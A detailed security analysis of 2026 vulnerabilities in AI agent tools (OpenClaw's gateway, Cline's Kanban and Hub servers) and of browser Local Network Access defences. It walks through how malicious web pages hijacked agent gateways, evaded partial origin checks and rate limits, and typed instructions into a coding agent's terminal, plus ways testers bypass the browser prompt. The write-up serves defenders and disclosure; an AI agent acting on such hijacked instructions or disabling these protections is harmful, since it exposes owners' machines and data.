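This gap is odd, because the one-click takeover was easier to prevent than the attacks for which MITRE had advice. Nobody has a reliable way to stop a language model from obeying hidden instructions, but a server can check an Origin header with a few lines of code. An agent can also require more than an ordinary login before anyone loosens its safety settings, such as confirmation by the owner at the computer itself. The gap probably exists because MITRE had organized its mitigations around AI models and had not yet added ordinary web defenses.

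MITRE also presents the four incidents as evidence of entirely new ways to attack software, which overstates how new the one-click takeover was. Schneider had described WebSocket hijacking in 2013, though against websites rather than a program that can run commands on its owner's computer.

### Request forgery or WebSocket hijacking

In its investigation, MITRE says the researchers connected to the local gateway through cross-site request forgery. depthfirst and MITRE's own case study call this step cross-site WebSocket hijacking, which is the right term because the script could read the gateway's replies.

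Cross-site request forgery better describes how the attack began, and Branquinho uses the term for that step. A page from one site made the browser open an address belonging to another, and opening it was enough to change a setting. The term doesn't fit perfectly, because in the classic attack a server acts on the forged request. Here, the gateway only delivered the control page, and the page's script changed the setting inside the browser when it read the link. The POST-only rule that Barth and colleagues proposed would therefore not have prevented it.

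The hijacking also differs slightly from Schneider's version, which relied on the victim's login cookie, because the attacker first had to steal a token.

The two terms describe flaws that need different fixes. The control page must get the user's consent before acting on an address in a link to stop the forgery, while the gateway must check where connections come from to stop the hijacking.

### What the January repair left open

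Since version 2026.1.29, the control page has asked the user to confirm any new gateway address supplied by a link before connecting to it. This addresses the token leak. Neither depthfirst nor OpenClaw's advisory mentions an origin check as part of the fix.

The confirmation was enough to stop the attack the researchers had demonstrated, because without the leak the attacker's script has no token to present. But it relies on the user to refuse an unfamiliar address, and it did not invalidate tokens that had already leaked. If the gateway still accepted every origin, an attacker with an old token could have used it the next time the victim visited a malicious page, even after the update. This is a good reason to follow depthfirst's advice to replace any token that might have leaked.

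NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes only the address taken from the link and the token sent to it. OpenClaw's advisory gives the same root cause. Someone who read either one could overlook the remaining problem and reasonably conclude that version 2026.1.29 had fixed everything.

*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, wrongly treats the flaw and a separate attack that guessed the gateway's password as one. The password attack shows why the missing origin check needed its own fix, because a page that can reach the gateway doesn't have to steal a token if it can guess the password.

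OpenClaw fixed two related flaws in version 2026.2.14. The first was another way to make the program connect to an untrusted gateway address, this time through one of the agent's tools (NVD's *CVE-2026-26322 Detail*). The second, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317*, let any website send commands to the local service that controls the agent's browser, for example to open tabs or change cookies.

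The gateway's own origin check took longer. An unofficial copy of the release notes, clawdbot.pages.dev (2026), lists a test version from February 24 that extended origin checks to browser connections "beyond Control UI/Webchat". The gateway was evidently already checking connections that identified themselves as the control page or the web chat, but other browser connections had gone unchecked for almost four weeks after the January repair.

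## February to May 2026: incomplete and missing origin checks in OpenClaw and Cline

The February release note about checks "beyond Control UI/Webchat" describes the fix for another flaw that could let attackers into OpenClaw's gateway. The security company Oasis Security disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-32025, on February 26, 2026, and news outlets call it ClawJacked. A web page could guess the gateway's password at hundreds of tries a second, then register itself as one of the owner's devices. The attack didn't need a stolen token, unlike January's one-click takeover (CVE-2026-25253). Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the page could also be on a legitimate site that the attacker had broken into, so the victim didn't have to follow a suspicious link.

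### An origin check that callers could avoid

Each program that connects to the gateway reports its client type, such as control page, web chat, command-line program or phone app. Luz (2026) explains in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that the gateway checked the Origin header only if the client identified itself as the control page or the web chat. A script on a malicious page could identify itself as the command-line program instead. The browser still put the attacker's site in the header, but the gateway ignored it.

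The exemption had a sensible reason, since command-line programs and phone apps often send no Origin header, but the gateway mistakenly based it on a name that the caller chooses. The gateway should have checked the header whenever it was present, because a browser always sends it when a page opens a WebSocket.

After reaching the gateway, the script still needed the password and an approved device to complete a takeover. Two more faults let it get past both requirements.

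After ten failed password attempts in a minute, the gateway refused further attempts from the same address for five minutes. It exempted the loopback address from this limit so that owners could not lock themselves out of their own machines, and it did not record wrong guesses from that address.

The rate limiter may not have been running on many gateways. When buerbaumer and Steinberger added it in *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting & brute-force protection*, it started only if the owner had configured it. *OpenClaw Access Control Reference*, an unofficial guide from February 2026, still describes it as off by default. Removing the loopback exemption would not have slowed the attack on gateways without a running limiter.

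The last fault was that the gateway skipped the owner's approval for new devices connecting from the loopback address. The signature each client gives when it connects shows that a returning device is the same one as before, but anyone can create a new pair of keys, so new devices need the owner's approval. Without that check, a script could create its own keys and the gateway would accept them without telling the owner.

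In Oasis's demonstration, a page on an unrelated website guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent. An attacker could also read the logs, list the owner's other connected devices and schedule jobs that would keep running after the victim closed the page. The gateway hides stored keys when a client requests its settings, but the attacker could tell the agent to search the owner's Slack messages for keys. Each connected device had its own policy on which commands it would run, though Luz notes that the attacker could also change approval policies.

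### Origin and network address as tests of trust

All three faults involve confusing two ways of deciding whether to trust a connection. Web security depends on which page started the connection, so a script from a stranger's site is untrusted no matter whose computer it runs on. Network checks use the address the connection comes from, and 127.0.0.1 means this computer. When a malicious page runs in a browser on the same machine as the gateway, its connection counts as foreign under the web rule but local under the network rule.

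OpenClaw's gateway used the first test for its partial origin check and the second for passwords and new devices. Neither is sufficient alone:

| Caller | Network address | Origin header | Trust it as local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's command-line program | 127.0.0.1 | Usually none | Yes |
| The gateway's own control page | 127.0.0.1 | The gateway's own address | Yes |
| A malicious page in the owner's browser | 127.0.0.1 | The attacker's site | No |
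| A program on another computer, if the gateway is open to the network | That computer's address | None, or whatever the program writes | No |

The gateway has to check both the connection's address and its Origin header, because the address doesn't distinguish the first three callers from each other and the fourth can omit or forge the header. It must relax its rules only for a connection that comes from the loopback address and has no foreign origin.

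Even then, a proxy on the same machine can make every remote visitor look local, because it accepts connections from the internet and passes them on from 127.0.0.1. Web proxies usually add headers with the visitor's real address. OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* advises owners not to rely on simpler forwarders to secure remote access, because they add no such headers and the gateway cannot tell their traffic from a local program's.

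### How long a password would last

In Oasis's lab, a script in an ordinary browser made more than 300 password guesses a second, even though each guess required a new connection and a new signature. At 300 a second, a list of 10,000 common passwords takes about 33 seconds to try, and a list of 100,000 takes about five and a half minutes.

The normal limit would have slowed this considerably. If an attacker makes ten guesses at once, waits out the five-minute lockout and repeats, 10,000 guesses require 999 lockouts, or about three and a half days. But in the limiter's code, the lockout starts only at the tenth failure within a minute. An attacker who stops at nine guesses a minute never triggers it and can make the same 10,000 guesses in 18.5 hours.

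The default token is far harder to guess. According to *OpenClaw Access Control Reference*, it consists of 48 random hexadecimal characters, each with 16 possible values. That makes 16⁴⁸ = 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible tokens. These are the times needed to try every possibility:

| Secret | 300 guesses a second | Nine a minute, no lockout | Ten at a time, then a lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a list of 10,000 passwords | 33 seconds | 18.5 hours | 3.5 days |
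| On a list of 100,000 passwords | 5.6 minutes | 7.7 days | 35 days |
| Eight random lowercase letters | 22 years | 44,000 years | 200,000 years |
| Default token | 7 × 10⁴⁷ years | 10⁵¹ years | 6 × 10⁵¹ years |

On average, an attacker finds the secret after trying half the possibilities, which makes no practical difference to the last two rows. A limiter matters for passwords that people make up, but not for a long random token.

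The attacker also has to keep the page open. In a 2007 experiment by Jackson and colleagues, the median ad stayed on screen for 32 seconds. In that time, a page could try 9,600 passwords at 300 a second, but only nine without triggering the lockout. The limiter would therefore have protected most people with a moderately common password, even from an attacker who avoided the lockout.

### Who was exposed

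Most people who accepted OpenClaw's default settings were probably safe from guessing, because the setup program generated a token for them. ClawJacked mainly threatened owners who had instead chosen a password that appears on lists used for guessing. Some owners had to use a password because OpenClaw requires one with Tailscale Funnel, which makes a local program reachable from the internet. A long, unusual phrase or a random password from a password manager can resist guessing, so Luz overstates the risk in writing that a human-chosen password "does not stand a chance".

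Owners who had turned authentication off or had not replaced a token leaked through the January flaw were also at risk, and an attacker did not need to guess a password to get in.

Luz found that in February 2026, Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox let a page served over HTTPS open a WebSocket to the gateway without asking the user. Safari blocked such connections because it does not let an encrypted page open an unencrypted WebSocket, even to the same computer.

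OpenClaw's maintainers called the flaw "serious, but conditional" in their advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reproduces. They list four conditions: the attacker's page can reach the gateway over the loopback address, the gateway uses a password, the victim opens the page, and the password is guessable. The gateway was reachable this way by default, and opening web pages is routine, so the two password conditions limited the number of victims. Oasis wrote in its announcement that any website could silently take full control, although the scenario it describes includes a password. The maintainers' description is more accurate for OpenClaw's users as a whole. Neither Oasis nor the maintainers estimated how many owners used a password.

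The severity scores range from 4.7 to 7.5, largely because of the same confusion about what counts as local. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* gives 7.5, based on an attack that comes over the network and needs the victim to do something. GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) gives 4.7, based on an attacker who already has some access to the computer and needs no help from the victim, which doesn't fit an attack by a web page. OSV lists one score of each kind, 7.5 and 5.7.

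### The February repair and its exception for proxies

OpenClaw's maintainers released the fix in version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of Oasis's report. Some outlets name the next version instead. For example, *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) gives 2026.2.26. That version also contains the fix, so readers who installed it were still protected. NVD published the CVE number on March 19, three weeks after Oasis published its technical paper.

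The maintainers fixed all three faults, which was sensible because the repairs cover for each other:

| Repair | What it would have done alone |
|---|---|
| Check the origin of browser connections, whatever the client calls itself | Refuse the attacker's page before it could log in |
| Limit failed passwords from browser connections, including those from the loopback address | Make guessing slow, but leave the weakest passwords at risk |
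| Stop approving new devices silently when they connect from a browser, except for the control page | Alert the owner to an unknown device, even if the page had guessed the password |

The maintainers' advisory does not mention removing devices that the gateway had already silently approved. An owner who used a weak password before the update has reason to check the list of paired devices and delete any they don't recognize.

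As of November 2026, OpenClaw's rules go a little further. The loopback exemption never applies to a connection with a browser's Origin header, and the owner cannot change this. The gateway also counts failures separately for each website that connects over the loopback address, so a hostile page cannot use up the allowance of the owner's control page. An attacker with many domain names would have many allowances, but this should matter little as long as the origin check rejects those pages first.

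The maintainers deliberately left one gap in the February repair. Some organizations put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a server that signs users in and forwards their requests with headers naming the user. In OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode, the gateway relies on those headers to identify the user and does not require a separate password. To keep these setups working, the maintainers did not apply the new origin check to connections that arrived with proxy headers.

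This was a mistake, because a request that comes through a proxy may still have started on a malicious page. According to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), the attack worked like this:

1. The victim's browser can reach the proxy, which recognizes the victim as an authorized user.
2. The victim opens a malicious page, which asks the browser for a WebSocket to the proxy.
3. The proxy adds the victim's identity and forwards the request, including the Origin header with the attacker's site.
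4. The gateway sees the proxy headers, skips the origin check and accepts the page as the victim.

The attack required no guessing and is close to one that Schneider described in 2013, in which a website trusts a login that the browser supplies automatically. In a test, a page from a foreign origin obtained administrator rights and read the gateway's configuration. The flaw, listed in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-32302*, has a severity score of 8.1. Version 2026.3.11 fixed it in March by checking the origin of every browser WebSocket connection, with or without proxy headers.

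In both the February and March flaws, OpenClaw already had working code to check an origin, but an attacker could avoid the check by falling into a category that the code skipped. A developer who adds an origin check should therefore test it from a foreign origin with every type of client and every login mode.

### Forged requests to the agent's browser

OpenClaw had made a similar mistake in the local server that controls the agent's browser. This flaw, CVE-2026-26317, has a severity score of 7.1. The server accepted ordinary HTTP requests on the loopback address and did not check which site had sent them. A malicious page could start or stop the browser, open tabs, and change cookies and other stored data.

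This was cross-site request forgery, so the page could cause these actions but could not read the replies. An attacker could still do harm by changing a cookie, for instance to sign the agent's browser in to an account the attacker controls. The attacker could then read any document the agent saved there.

According to Kodem's *CVE-2026-26317*, version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw by rejecting requests to change something if the Origin or Referer header shows a site outside the loopback address. The server also checks `Sec-Fetch-Site`, a newer header in which the browser reports whether a request comes from the same site or another one. A page can't alter this header either, and it gives the server a clue if the other two are missing. Command-line programs that send none of these headers can still connect. For people who could not update, the maintainers recommended turning on a token or password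 for the browser-control server.

The rule closely resembles the one that Barth and colleagues proposed in 2008. Going by the version dates, OpenClaw added it about eleven days before the ClawJacked repair, but only to this server. The gateway kept its partial origin check until version 2026.2.25.

### Cline Kanban had no check at all

On May 7, 2026, Oasis published a flaw in Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's Kanban feature is a board in the browser where developers can create tasks and watch the agent work. A local server on port 3484 connects the board to the agent. Many developers may have started the server without choosing to, because Cline's *v3.76.0* (2026), released on March 26, made the command-line tool open Kanban by default.

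The server offered three WebSocket endpoints, meaning three addresses for different kinds of connection. None of them checked the origin or required a password or token. Layani (2026), in *Hijacking the Agent*, describes what each one exposed:

| Endpoint | Normal purpose | What a malicious page could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace state | Keep the board up to date | Read project locations, task descriptions, code branch names and chats with the agent, and follow changes live |
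| Terminal | Show the agent's output and pass on what the developer types | Type an instruction to the agent and submit it |
| Session control | Manage running tasks | Stop a task |

The terminal and session-control endpoints required the identifier of a particular task, but the workspace endpoint sent the identifiers of all active tasks to anyone who connected. A page could stay connected to that endpoint until the developer started a task, then use the task's identifier to reach the agent's terminal.

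Taking over the computer therefore required an active task. As in Branquinho's attack on OpenClaw, the attacker also had to give the instruction to the language model, which could in principle refuse. But the model had little basis for refusing, because the instruction arrived in the same way as text the developer typed.

By default, Cline also ran commands without asking for approval. Layani recommends turning this setting off. Doing so would have helped if the developer had to approve commands somewhere the attacker's page could not reach. If the approval prompt appeared in the agent's terminal, the page might have been able to answer it too.

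Layani gives the flaw a severity of 9.7, and the public databases list it at 9.6. Both are well above every score for ClawJacked, which makes sense because an attacker using this flaw had no password to guess. The attacker could also read the workspace when no task was active. Code branches and task descriptions can reveal unreleased products, and developers sometimes paste passwords or keys into a chat with an agent.

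An attack would also have been hard to notice. The server did not record the origin of connections, and the attacker's instructions appeared among the developer's own. Layani adds that security software on the computer would detect the agent starting a shell command, which coding agents normally do. ClawJacked was similarly hard to notice because OpenClaw's gateway did not log failed guesses from the loopback address.

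### The repair and the confusion over versions

Oasis tested version 0.1.59 of the Kanban package, and *Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) gives 0.1.66 as the fixed version. The advisory, *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (OSV, 2026), recommends that the server accept only the board's own origin and require a random token that it creates each time it starts. An origin check suits this server well because its normal client is a web page at a known address, unlike the normal client of Claude Code's editor extension.

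The two measures work best together. Under the advisory's proposal, the board receives the token when its page loads. An attacker using DNS rebinding could load that page and read the token, much as Ormandy did with Transmission's session number in 2018. The origin check would still stop the attacker from opening the WebSocket, because the browser would report the attacker's domain as the origin.

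Developers who relied on the public databases could easily have missed the patch. OSV's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), dated June 1, describes the flaw as unpatched, although Oasis had announced a patch more than three weeks earlier. The text probably came from an earlier draft of the advisory. The databases also list the flaw under the Cline command-line tool, in versions up to 2.13.0. The vulnerable code was in the separate Kanban package, so developers need to check that package's version.

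### Which browsers the demonstration covered

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that browsers restrict websites' ordinary requests to the local machine but not their WebSocket connections to it. Layani goes further, saying that the browser offers no automatic protection. This was out of date for Chrome by May. According to Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 147* (2026), the version released on April 7 asks for the user's permission before a public site opens a WebSocket to a local address.

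The advisory lists Firefox, Chrome and Arc, another browser based on Chromium, as the browsers Oasis tested, but gives no version numbers. Oasis evidently ran the tests after the command-line tool began opening Kanban by default in late March, so they could have come shortly before or after Chrome's change. The demonstration does not establish that, on the day Oasis published it, the attack worked without a prompt in an up-to-date copy of Chrome.

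Safari is not on the list. Its rule against unencrypted WebSockets, which blocked ClawJacked, applies only to pages served over HTTPS, and Oasis served its Cline demonstration over plain HTTP.

### The same fault in Cline's dashboard

Two months later, the same weakness turned up in another of Cline's local servers. The Cline Hub dashboard accepted WebSocket connections from any origin, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026), published on July 8. The dashboard could require a secret, but it let callers in without one if the owner had not set a secret and the server listened only on 127.0.0.1.

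A malicious page could read the developer's workspace, change the settings for MCP and model providers, and run commands if the developer had set up a model. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-59723 Detail* gives 3.0.30 as the fixed version. Updating the Kanban package in May would not have fixed the dashboard, because it was a separate server that also lacked an origin check.

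## October 2025 to late 2026: browsers ask before a site contacts the local network

Cline's second unprotected server shows the weakness of fixing local programs one at a time. Each maker has to discover the problem, and each user has to install the fix. A browser can protect all these programs at once, because a web page can reach them only through the browser. Google first tried this in Chrome in 2021 with a design that relied on permission from the local device, but abandoned it. Under the replacement design, the browser asks the user instead, and by August 2026 both Chrome and Firefox included it.

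### Private Network Access

Under Google's original design, Private Network Access, Chrome would send a preflight request before letting a public site contact a private address. The device had to reply with a header allowing the contact. A router or local program whose makers didn't know about the scheme would not send that header, so Chrome would drop the site's request. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* notes that such devices are often not prepared for forged requests.

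As a smaller first step, Google made Chrome 94 and later versions block public pages served over plain HTTP from loading anything from private addresses, unless the site had signed up for a temporary exemption. Rigoudy (2021), in *Request for opinion*, estimated that at most 0.1% of page visits involved such requests.

Many of the affected sites then had trouble moving to HTTPS. Browsers normally stop an encrypted page from loading unencrypted content, known as mixed content. A printer or router often can't support encryption because it has no globally unique name and so can't get a certificate. A site that moved to HTTPS could therefore lose contact with the device it was built to control.

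Chrome 124 added a permission prompt to get around this. But the device had to supply a name, such as "My Smart Toothbrush", and an ID number for the prompt, as Luo explains in *The Private Network Access (PNA) for non-secure contexts deprecation trial is ending*. That again required new software on the device.

The preflight requests never got past a trial stage. Chrome 104 began sending them, but a failure only produced a warning for developers. Google planned to enforce them from Chrome 130, but announced in October 2024 that compatibility problems had stopped the rollout (Chrome, *Private Network Access on hold*, 2024). In *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) attributes such problems to the decision to make the receiving device responsible.

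The abandoned design had one advantage over its replacement, which lets forged requests through if the user grants permission. A developer who forgot to check origins would probably also have failed to add the new header, so Chrome would have blocked the requests whatever the user clicked.

### How Local Network Access decides when to ask

Google announced the replacement, Local Network Access, in June 2025. The browser sorts every address into one of three groups. MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers, defines a loopback address as one that only the same device can reach, a local address as one that only the same network can reach, and a public address as one that anyone on the internet can reach. The browser asks the user when a request goes from a more public group to a more private one:

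| Where the page came from | What it tries to contact | Does the browser ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Public site | Public address | No |
| Public site | Local or loopback address | Yes |
| Local site, such as a company intranet | Loopback address | Yes |
| Local site | Another local address | No |
| Loopback address | Any address | No |

The browser classifies a request by the numeric address it connects to, not the name in the link. A request to a domain name that points to 127.0.0.1 therefore counts as loopback. So does a request to 0.0.0.0, which got past Chrome's earlier defense.

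Only secure pages, in practice those served over HTTPS, can ask for permission. Chrome silently rejects local requests from other public pages. The permission belongs to the site, so if a permitted site used plain HTTP, anyone who controlled the visitor's Wi-Fi network could insert a script into its pages and use the permission too.

The HTTPS rule would have brought back the problem with printers and routers, so the browser relaxes its ban on mixed content once the user agrees. To do this, it must be able to identify a request as local before sending it. A private numeric address or a name ending in `.local` is enough, and developers can label requests to other names as local. Chrome then checks the label against the address it finds, because a site could otherwise use the label to load unencrypted content from anywhere. Chromium estimated that at most 0.004% of page loads would still be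 affected by the ban.

A frame displays one page inside another. By default, a frame from another site can't contact local addresses, but the outer page can delegate that right to it. The browser then treats the frame's request as the outer page's own and stores the user's answer under the outer page's site. An advertisement in a frame therefore can't reach an agent's port unless the surrounding site allows it. A script that the site loads directly into its page doesn't need this delegation, because the browser treats it as part of the page.

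Service workers and shared workers are scripts that run in the background and don't belong to a single page. Chrome couldn't show a prompt for them when Google announced the feature, so they could contact local addresses only if the user had already given the site permission. A site that relied on a worker had to trigger the prompt from an ordinary page first.

Chrome 145 split the permission in two, one for the local network and one for loopback addresses. Someone who lets a website find their printer no longer also gives it access to programs on their own computer. But the loopback permission covers every port, so a site that is granted it for a good reason, to contact one local program, can also contact an agent's gateway.

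### Chrome's rollout and the case for WebSockets

Google offered the new rule for testing in Chrome 138, tried it on half the users of its pre-release versions and made it standard in Chrome 142 in October 2025. It covered ordinary requests by scripts, images and other page content, as well as pages loading inside frames. It did not cover WebSockets, which the attacks on Claude Code's extensions, OpenClaw and Cline all used.

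Google planned to extend the permission prompt to WebSockets in Chrome 144. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* cites "holidays and enterprise concerns" for postponing this to Chrome 147, which came out in April 2026. The delay mattered for OpenClaw because Chrome 144 still had no prompt for WebSockets when researchers found the one-click takeover in January.

Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a discussion from February and March, gives Chrome engineers' evidence that the change was safe. Roughly 0.1% of page loads opened a WebSocket to a local or loopback address, and that share had been steady for months. It measures how often Chrome might have to ask the user for permission, rather than how often a site would break. Sites were likely to break if they opened the connection from a frame or a background worker, or if the user refused. The engineers also thought the figure was inflated,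 because some sites try local connections only to detect fraud.

A reviewer objected that a voluntary trial is a poor test of compatibility because it depends on developers hearing about the trial. The engineers cited their usage counters and later added that they had switched the rule on for half of Chrome's beta users. They also kept a way to turn the rule off remotely. Three reviewers approved the release in March.

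Sites that still used plain HTTP could apply for a temporary exemption from the secure-page requirement. The engineers proposed extending the exemption from Chrome 146 to Chrome 152 to give sites that use WebSockets time to move.

Other Chromium-based browsers inherit the code but can release it on their own schedule. In *Chromium 141 is coming, SharePoint admins should act before October 2025* (2025), Topedia expected the first version of the rule to arrive in Microsoft's Edge 143 in December 2025.

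### Firefox and Safari

Mozilla's motive was partly privacy. In June 2025, researchers revealed that Meta and Yandex had been tracking people on Android through the loopback address. Scripts on many websites passed identifiers to the companies' apps, which were listening on the same phone. This let the companies connect a person's browsing to their app account, even if they had cleared their cookies. A Mozilla talk at the developer conference FOSDEM, *Cleaning Up Local Mess*, presents Local Network Access as a response to this and to older flaws in local devices.

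Firefox 149 applied the rule to people who had chosen strict tracking protection. The release notes for Firefox 150 announced it for everyone, but LWN (2026) reported that Mozilla removed the entry within a day or so. The wider rollout began with Firefox 151 and, according to CyberInsider, reached all desktop users by default in Firefox 153. Mozilla had planned to extend the rule to WebSockets in the same version. smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, moved this to Firefox 154 because the change had not yet had a full cycle of testing in the nightly version.

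| Browser | Ordinary requests | WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Version 142, October 2025 | Version 147, April 2026 |
| Firefox on desktop | Gradually from version 151, all users from version 153, July 2026 | Version 154, August 2026 |
| Safari | No prompt as of July 2026 | No prompt as of July 2026 |

In July, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) promised the protection for Android in later releases.

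Safari is well behind. Developers of WebKit, its engine, have had an open task for the feature since January 2023. Van Ieperen reports that Apple has said it intends to support the standard, but Chao (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, wrote in February that WebKit had given Chrome's engineers no official response, only some comments on the permissions' names. By late July 2026, Gower (2026), in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, was adding the rule's logic to WebKit. No prompt existed yet, so the code denied every request that needed one.

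A companion patch runs the check at each redirect and when the final response arrives. If Apple releases it in that form, the check may come too late to stop a forged command, because the local program will already have received the request. Safari still has its older rule against unencrypted WebSockets from HTTPS pages.

### What the rule does not cover

WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, is the best-known gap in the rule. Meta's tracking scripts used part of it to send identifiers to the company's apps. WebRTC's developers have added code that can check for permission, and MDN lists WebRTC among the connections the rule covers. But that list describes the design, and the Chrome releases that applied the rule to ordinary requests and WebSockets did not apply it to WebRTC.

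Chromium planned in its *Intent to Ship* to add a prompt in Chrome 147 for WebTransport, a newer alternative to WebSockets. Firefox's tests for WebTransport were still switched off when Mozilla extended its check to WebSockets. Chrome Platform Status describes a fix in Chrome 154 for another gap, which let sites avoid the check by using Background Fetch, a feature for large downloads. Android apps that display web pages through Android's built-in WebView always grant the permission, because WebView has no way to ask for it. Android is adding a separate permission for the app itself.

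The WebRTC and WebTransport gaps matter more for tracking than for attacks on agents. The vulnerable agent servers accepted ordinary web requests and WebSocket connections, and a page can't make either with WebRTC or WebTransport. In tracking, a cooperating app can listen for whatever the browser can send.

Main-frame navigation, in which a link or script sends a whole tab or window to a new address, is a more serious omission for agents. Because the rule doesn't cover it, a page can still send the visitor's browser to an address on their own computer without a prompt. The page can't read the response, but a badly designed local server may act on the request anyway, so servers still need the old protections against cross-site request forgery.

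### The Radboud evaluation

van Ieperen's study, a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands from February 2026, is the most detailed independent test of the rule. It first looked for ways around the prompt. Using a test site that Google provides, van Ieperen tried unusual ways of writing a loopback address, including 0.0.0.0 and several forms in the newer IPv6 format. None of these avoided the prompt.

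The study then visited the top 45,000 sites on a list of popular websites, using Chrome 143 on nine rented servers in New York, and recorded all the network traffic. A script made it appear to each site that permission had already been granted, in case a malicious site would attack only when no prompt would appear. None of the sites checked whether they had permission. Most of the local requests came from scripts that detect bots, from sites trying to reach their own desktop programs, and from developers' mistakes. One Colombian government site, for example, tried to load images from a private address that only its own staff could have reached.

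The crawl found no clear case of a site getting around the rule. This is weak evidence about attackers, who have little reason to put an exploit on a popular home page where anyone can find it. The crawl also used Linux servers, so it would have missed sites that contact local programs only on Windows or phones.

van Ieperen concludes that the prompt is effective against traditional DNS rebinding. The same-origin policy compares names, which stay the same during that attack, while Local Network Access compares addresses, which do not. The attacker's page usually can't even ask for permission, because it has to use plain HTTP. The private server has no certificate for the attacker's domain, so an encrypted connection would fail.

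Near the end of van Ieperen's work, someone reported a new form of DNS rebinding that gets around the rule through main-frame navigation. The attack opens a new window, which the victim might notice. Van Ieperen had not yet verified the report, but it is a good reason for local servers to keep checking the Host header.

The rule does much less against someone who controls both a website and a program on the visitor's device, as Meta and Yandex did. The website and the program need to exchange only a short identifier, and van Ieperen found a new way to send one. When a browser starts an encrypted connection, it normally sends the site's name before encryption begins. Van Ieperen registered a domain whose subdomains all point to 127.0.0.1, so a page could put a message in the subdomain and request an encrypted connection to it. The listening program received the name, but the connection then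 failed because the program did not support encryption. Chrome 144 showed a prompt only after a successful connection, so the user never saw one. A test version of Firefox did show a prompt, but then sent the name even if the user refused.

Van Ieperen recommends that the browser ask the user as soon as it finds a program listening, before encryption starts. Asking earlier, before any contact, would also close a smaller leak, in which the message is hidden in the choice of loopback address. But users would then see prompts when no program was listening, up to 73 across the crawl.

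This channel is of little use for taking over an agent. It carries only a site name in one direction, and a gateway would reject it as a malformed request.

### The earlier attacks against a current browser

Someone who repeated the earlier attacks against an up-to-date copy of Chrome or Firefox should get these results, going by the rule's design:

| Attack | What the browser does | What remains possible |
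|---|---|---|
| DNS rebinding against Transmission (2018) | Rejects the request, because the page uses plain HTTP | Possibly the new form that opens a window |
| Joining a Zoom call through an image (2019) | Asks first | Sending the whole window to Zoom's local server |
| A command to MCP Inspector (2025) | Asks first | Probably sending the whole window to the proxy |
| A WebSocket to Claude Code's extension (2025) | Asks first | The attack, if the user clicks Allow |
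| OpenClaw's one-click takeover (January 2026) | Asks before the attacker's script reaches the gateway | The theft of the token |
| Password guessing against OpenClaw, or ClawJacked (February 2026) | Asks before the first guess | The attack, if the user clicks Allow |
| Cline Kanban, as Oasis demonstrated it (May 2026) | Rejects the connection, because the page uses plain HTTP | The same attack from an HTTPS page, if the user clicks Allow |

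The prompt would have interrupted the OpenClaw takeover only near its end. The attack began by opening OpenClaw's control page, and this kind of main-frame navigation doesn't trigger the prompt. That page then sent the token to the attacker's server, which needed no permission because the request went from a loopback page to a public address. If the gateway was open to the internet, an attacker could still use the token from another computer, so OpenClaw also needed its own fix.

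The browser also doesn't ask if an owner puts a gateway behind a proxy with a public address, because it treats the connection as an ordinary one between public sites. In such a setup, an attacker could exploit the March flaw in OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode without triggering a prompt.

### Whether people will refuse

The outcome of most of these attacks now depends on whether the user grants permission. Chrome's counters measured how often sites contact local addresses, and van Ieperen's crawl involved no human users, so neither shows how many people would refuse a malicious site's request.

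van Ieperen expects prompt fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to accept them all. The prompt is technical, and many requests for local access are legitimate. Some companies' sign-in pages contact a security program on the employee's computer, and the website of Plex, a media player, connects to servers in people's homes. Topedia warned administrators that employees would see the prompt when they opened OneDrive or SharePoint document libraries.

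Clicking Block can also cut people off from sites they need. Twingate's remote-access software routes traffic in a way that makes a company's internal sites look local to Chrome, so employees who clicked Block could lose access to those sites. After that, people may well click Allow the next time.

Employers can avoid some of this by approving particular sites in advance. They can also approve every site at once, which restores the behavior from before the rule.

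Once a user has allowed a site, the browser does not warn them again. If an attacker later breaks into that site, or one of its advertising scripts turns malicious, the attacker's code has the same permission. Localtonet's *Chrome Local Network Access for APIs and WebSockets* (2026) notes that clicking Allow does not authenticate anyone. It only lets the browser attempt a connection, which the local server must still accept or reject.

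### Browsers that agents control

An agent's browser often runs unattended, so there may be no one to answer a prompt. The available evidence comes from software testers, who use many of the same automation tools as agents. *Handle Chrome's Local Network Access permission prompt*, a report by sam-yh to the developers of the testing tool TestCafe, found that Chrome 141 showed the prompt during automated tests and that the tests stopped until something dealt with it. The same happened in headless mode, where the browser has no visible window. Chrome's automated mode therefore does not switch the rule off, and an unanswered prompt keeps the page from reaching the local server.

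But whoever starts an automated browser can bypass the prompt. Autify's *How to bypass the local access permission dialog*, a help page for another testing service, gives customers two ways to keep the prompt from interrupting a test. One starts the browser with several security features turned off, which Autify advises doing only in a test environment. The other uses Playwright to grant the permission in advance. An agent developer whose program keeps stopping at the prompt could easily copy these settings, which would remove the protection from a browser that opens strangers' pages.

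Agents often use a separate copy of Chromium that does not update with the owner's browser, so it may also be out of date. Versions before 138 do not have the rule, versions 138 to 141 may not have it switched on, and versions 142 to 146 do not apply it to WebSockets by default.

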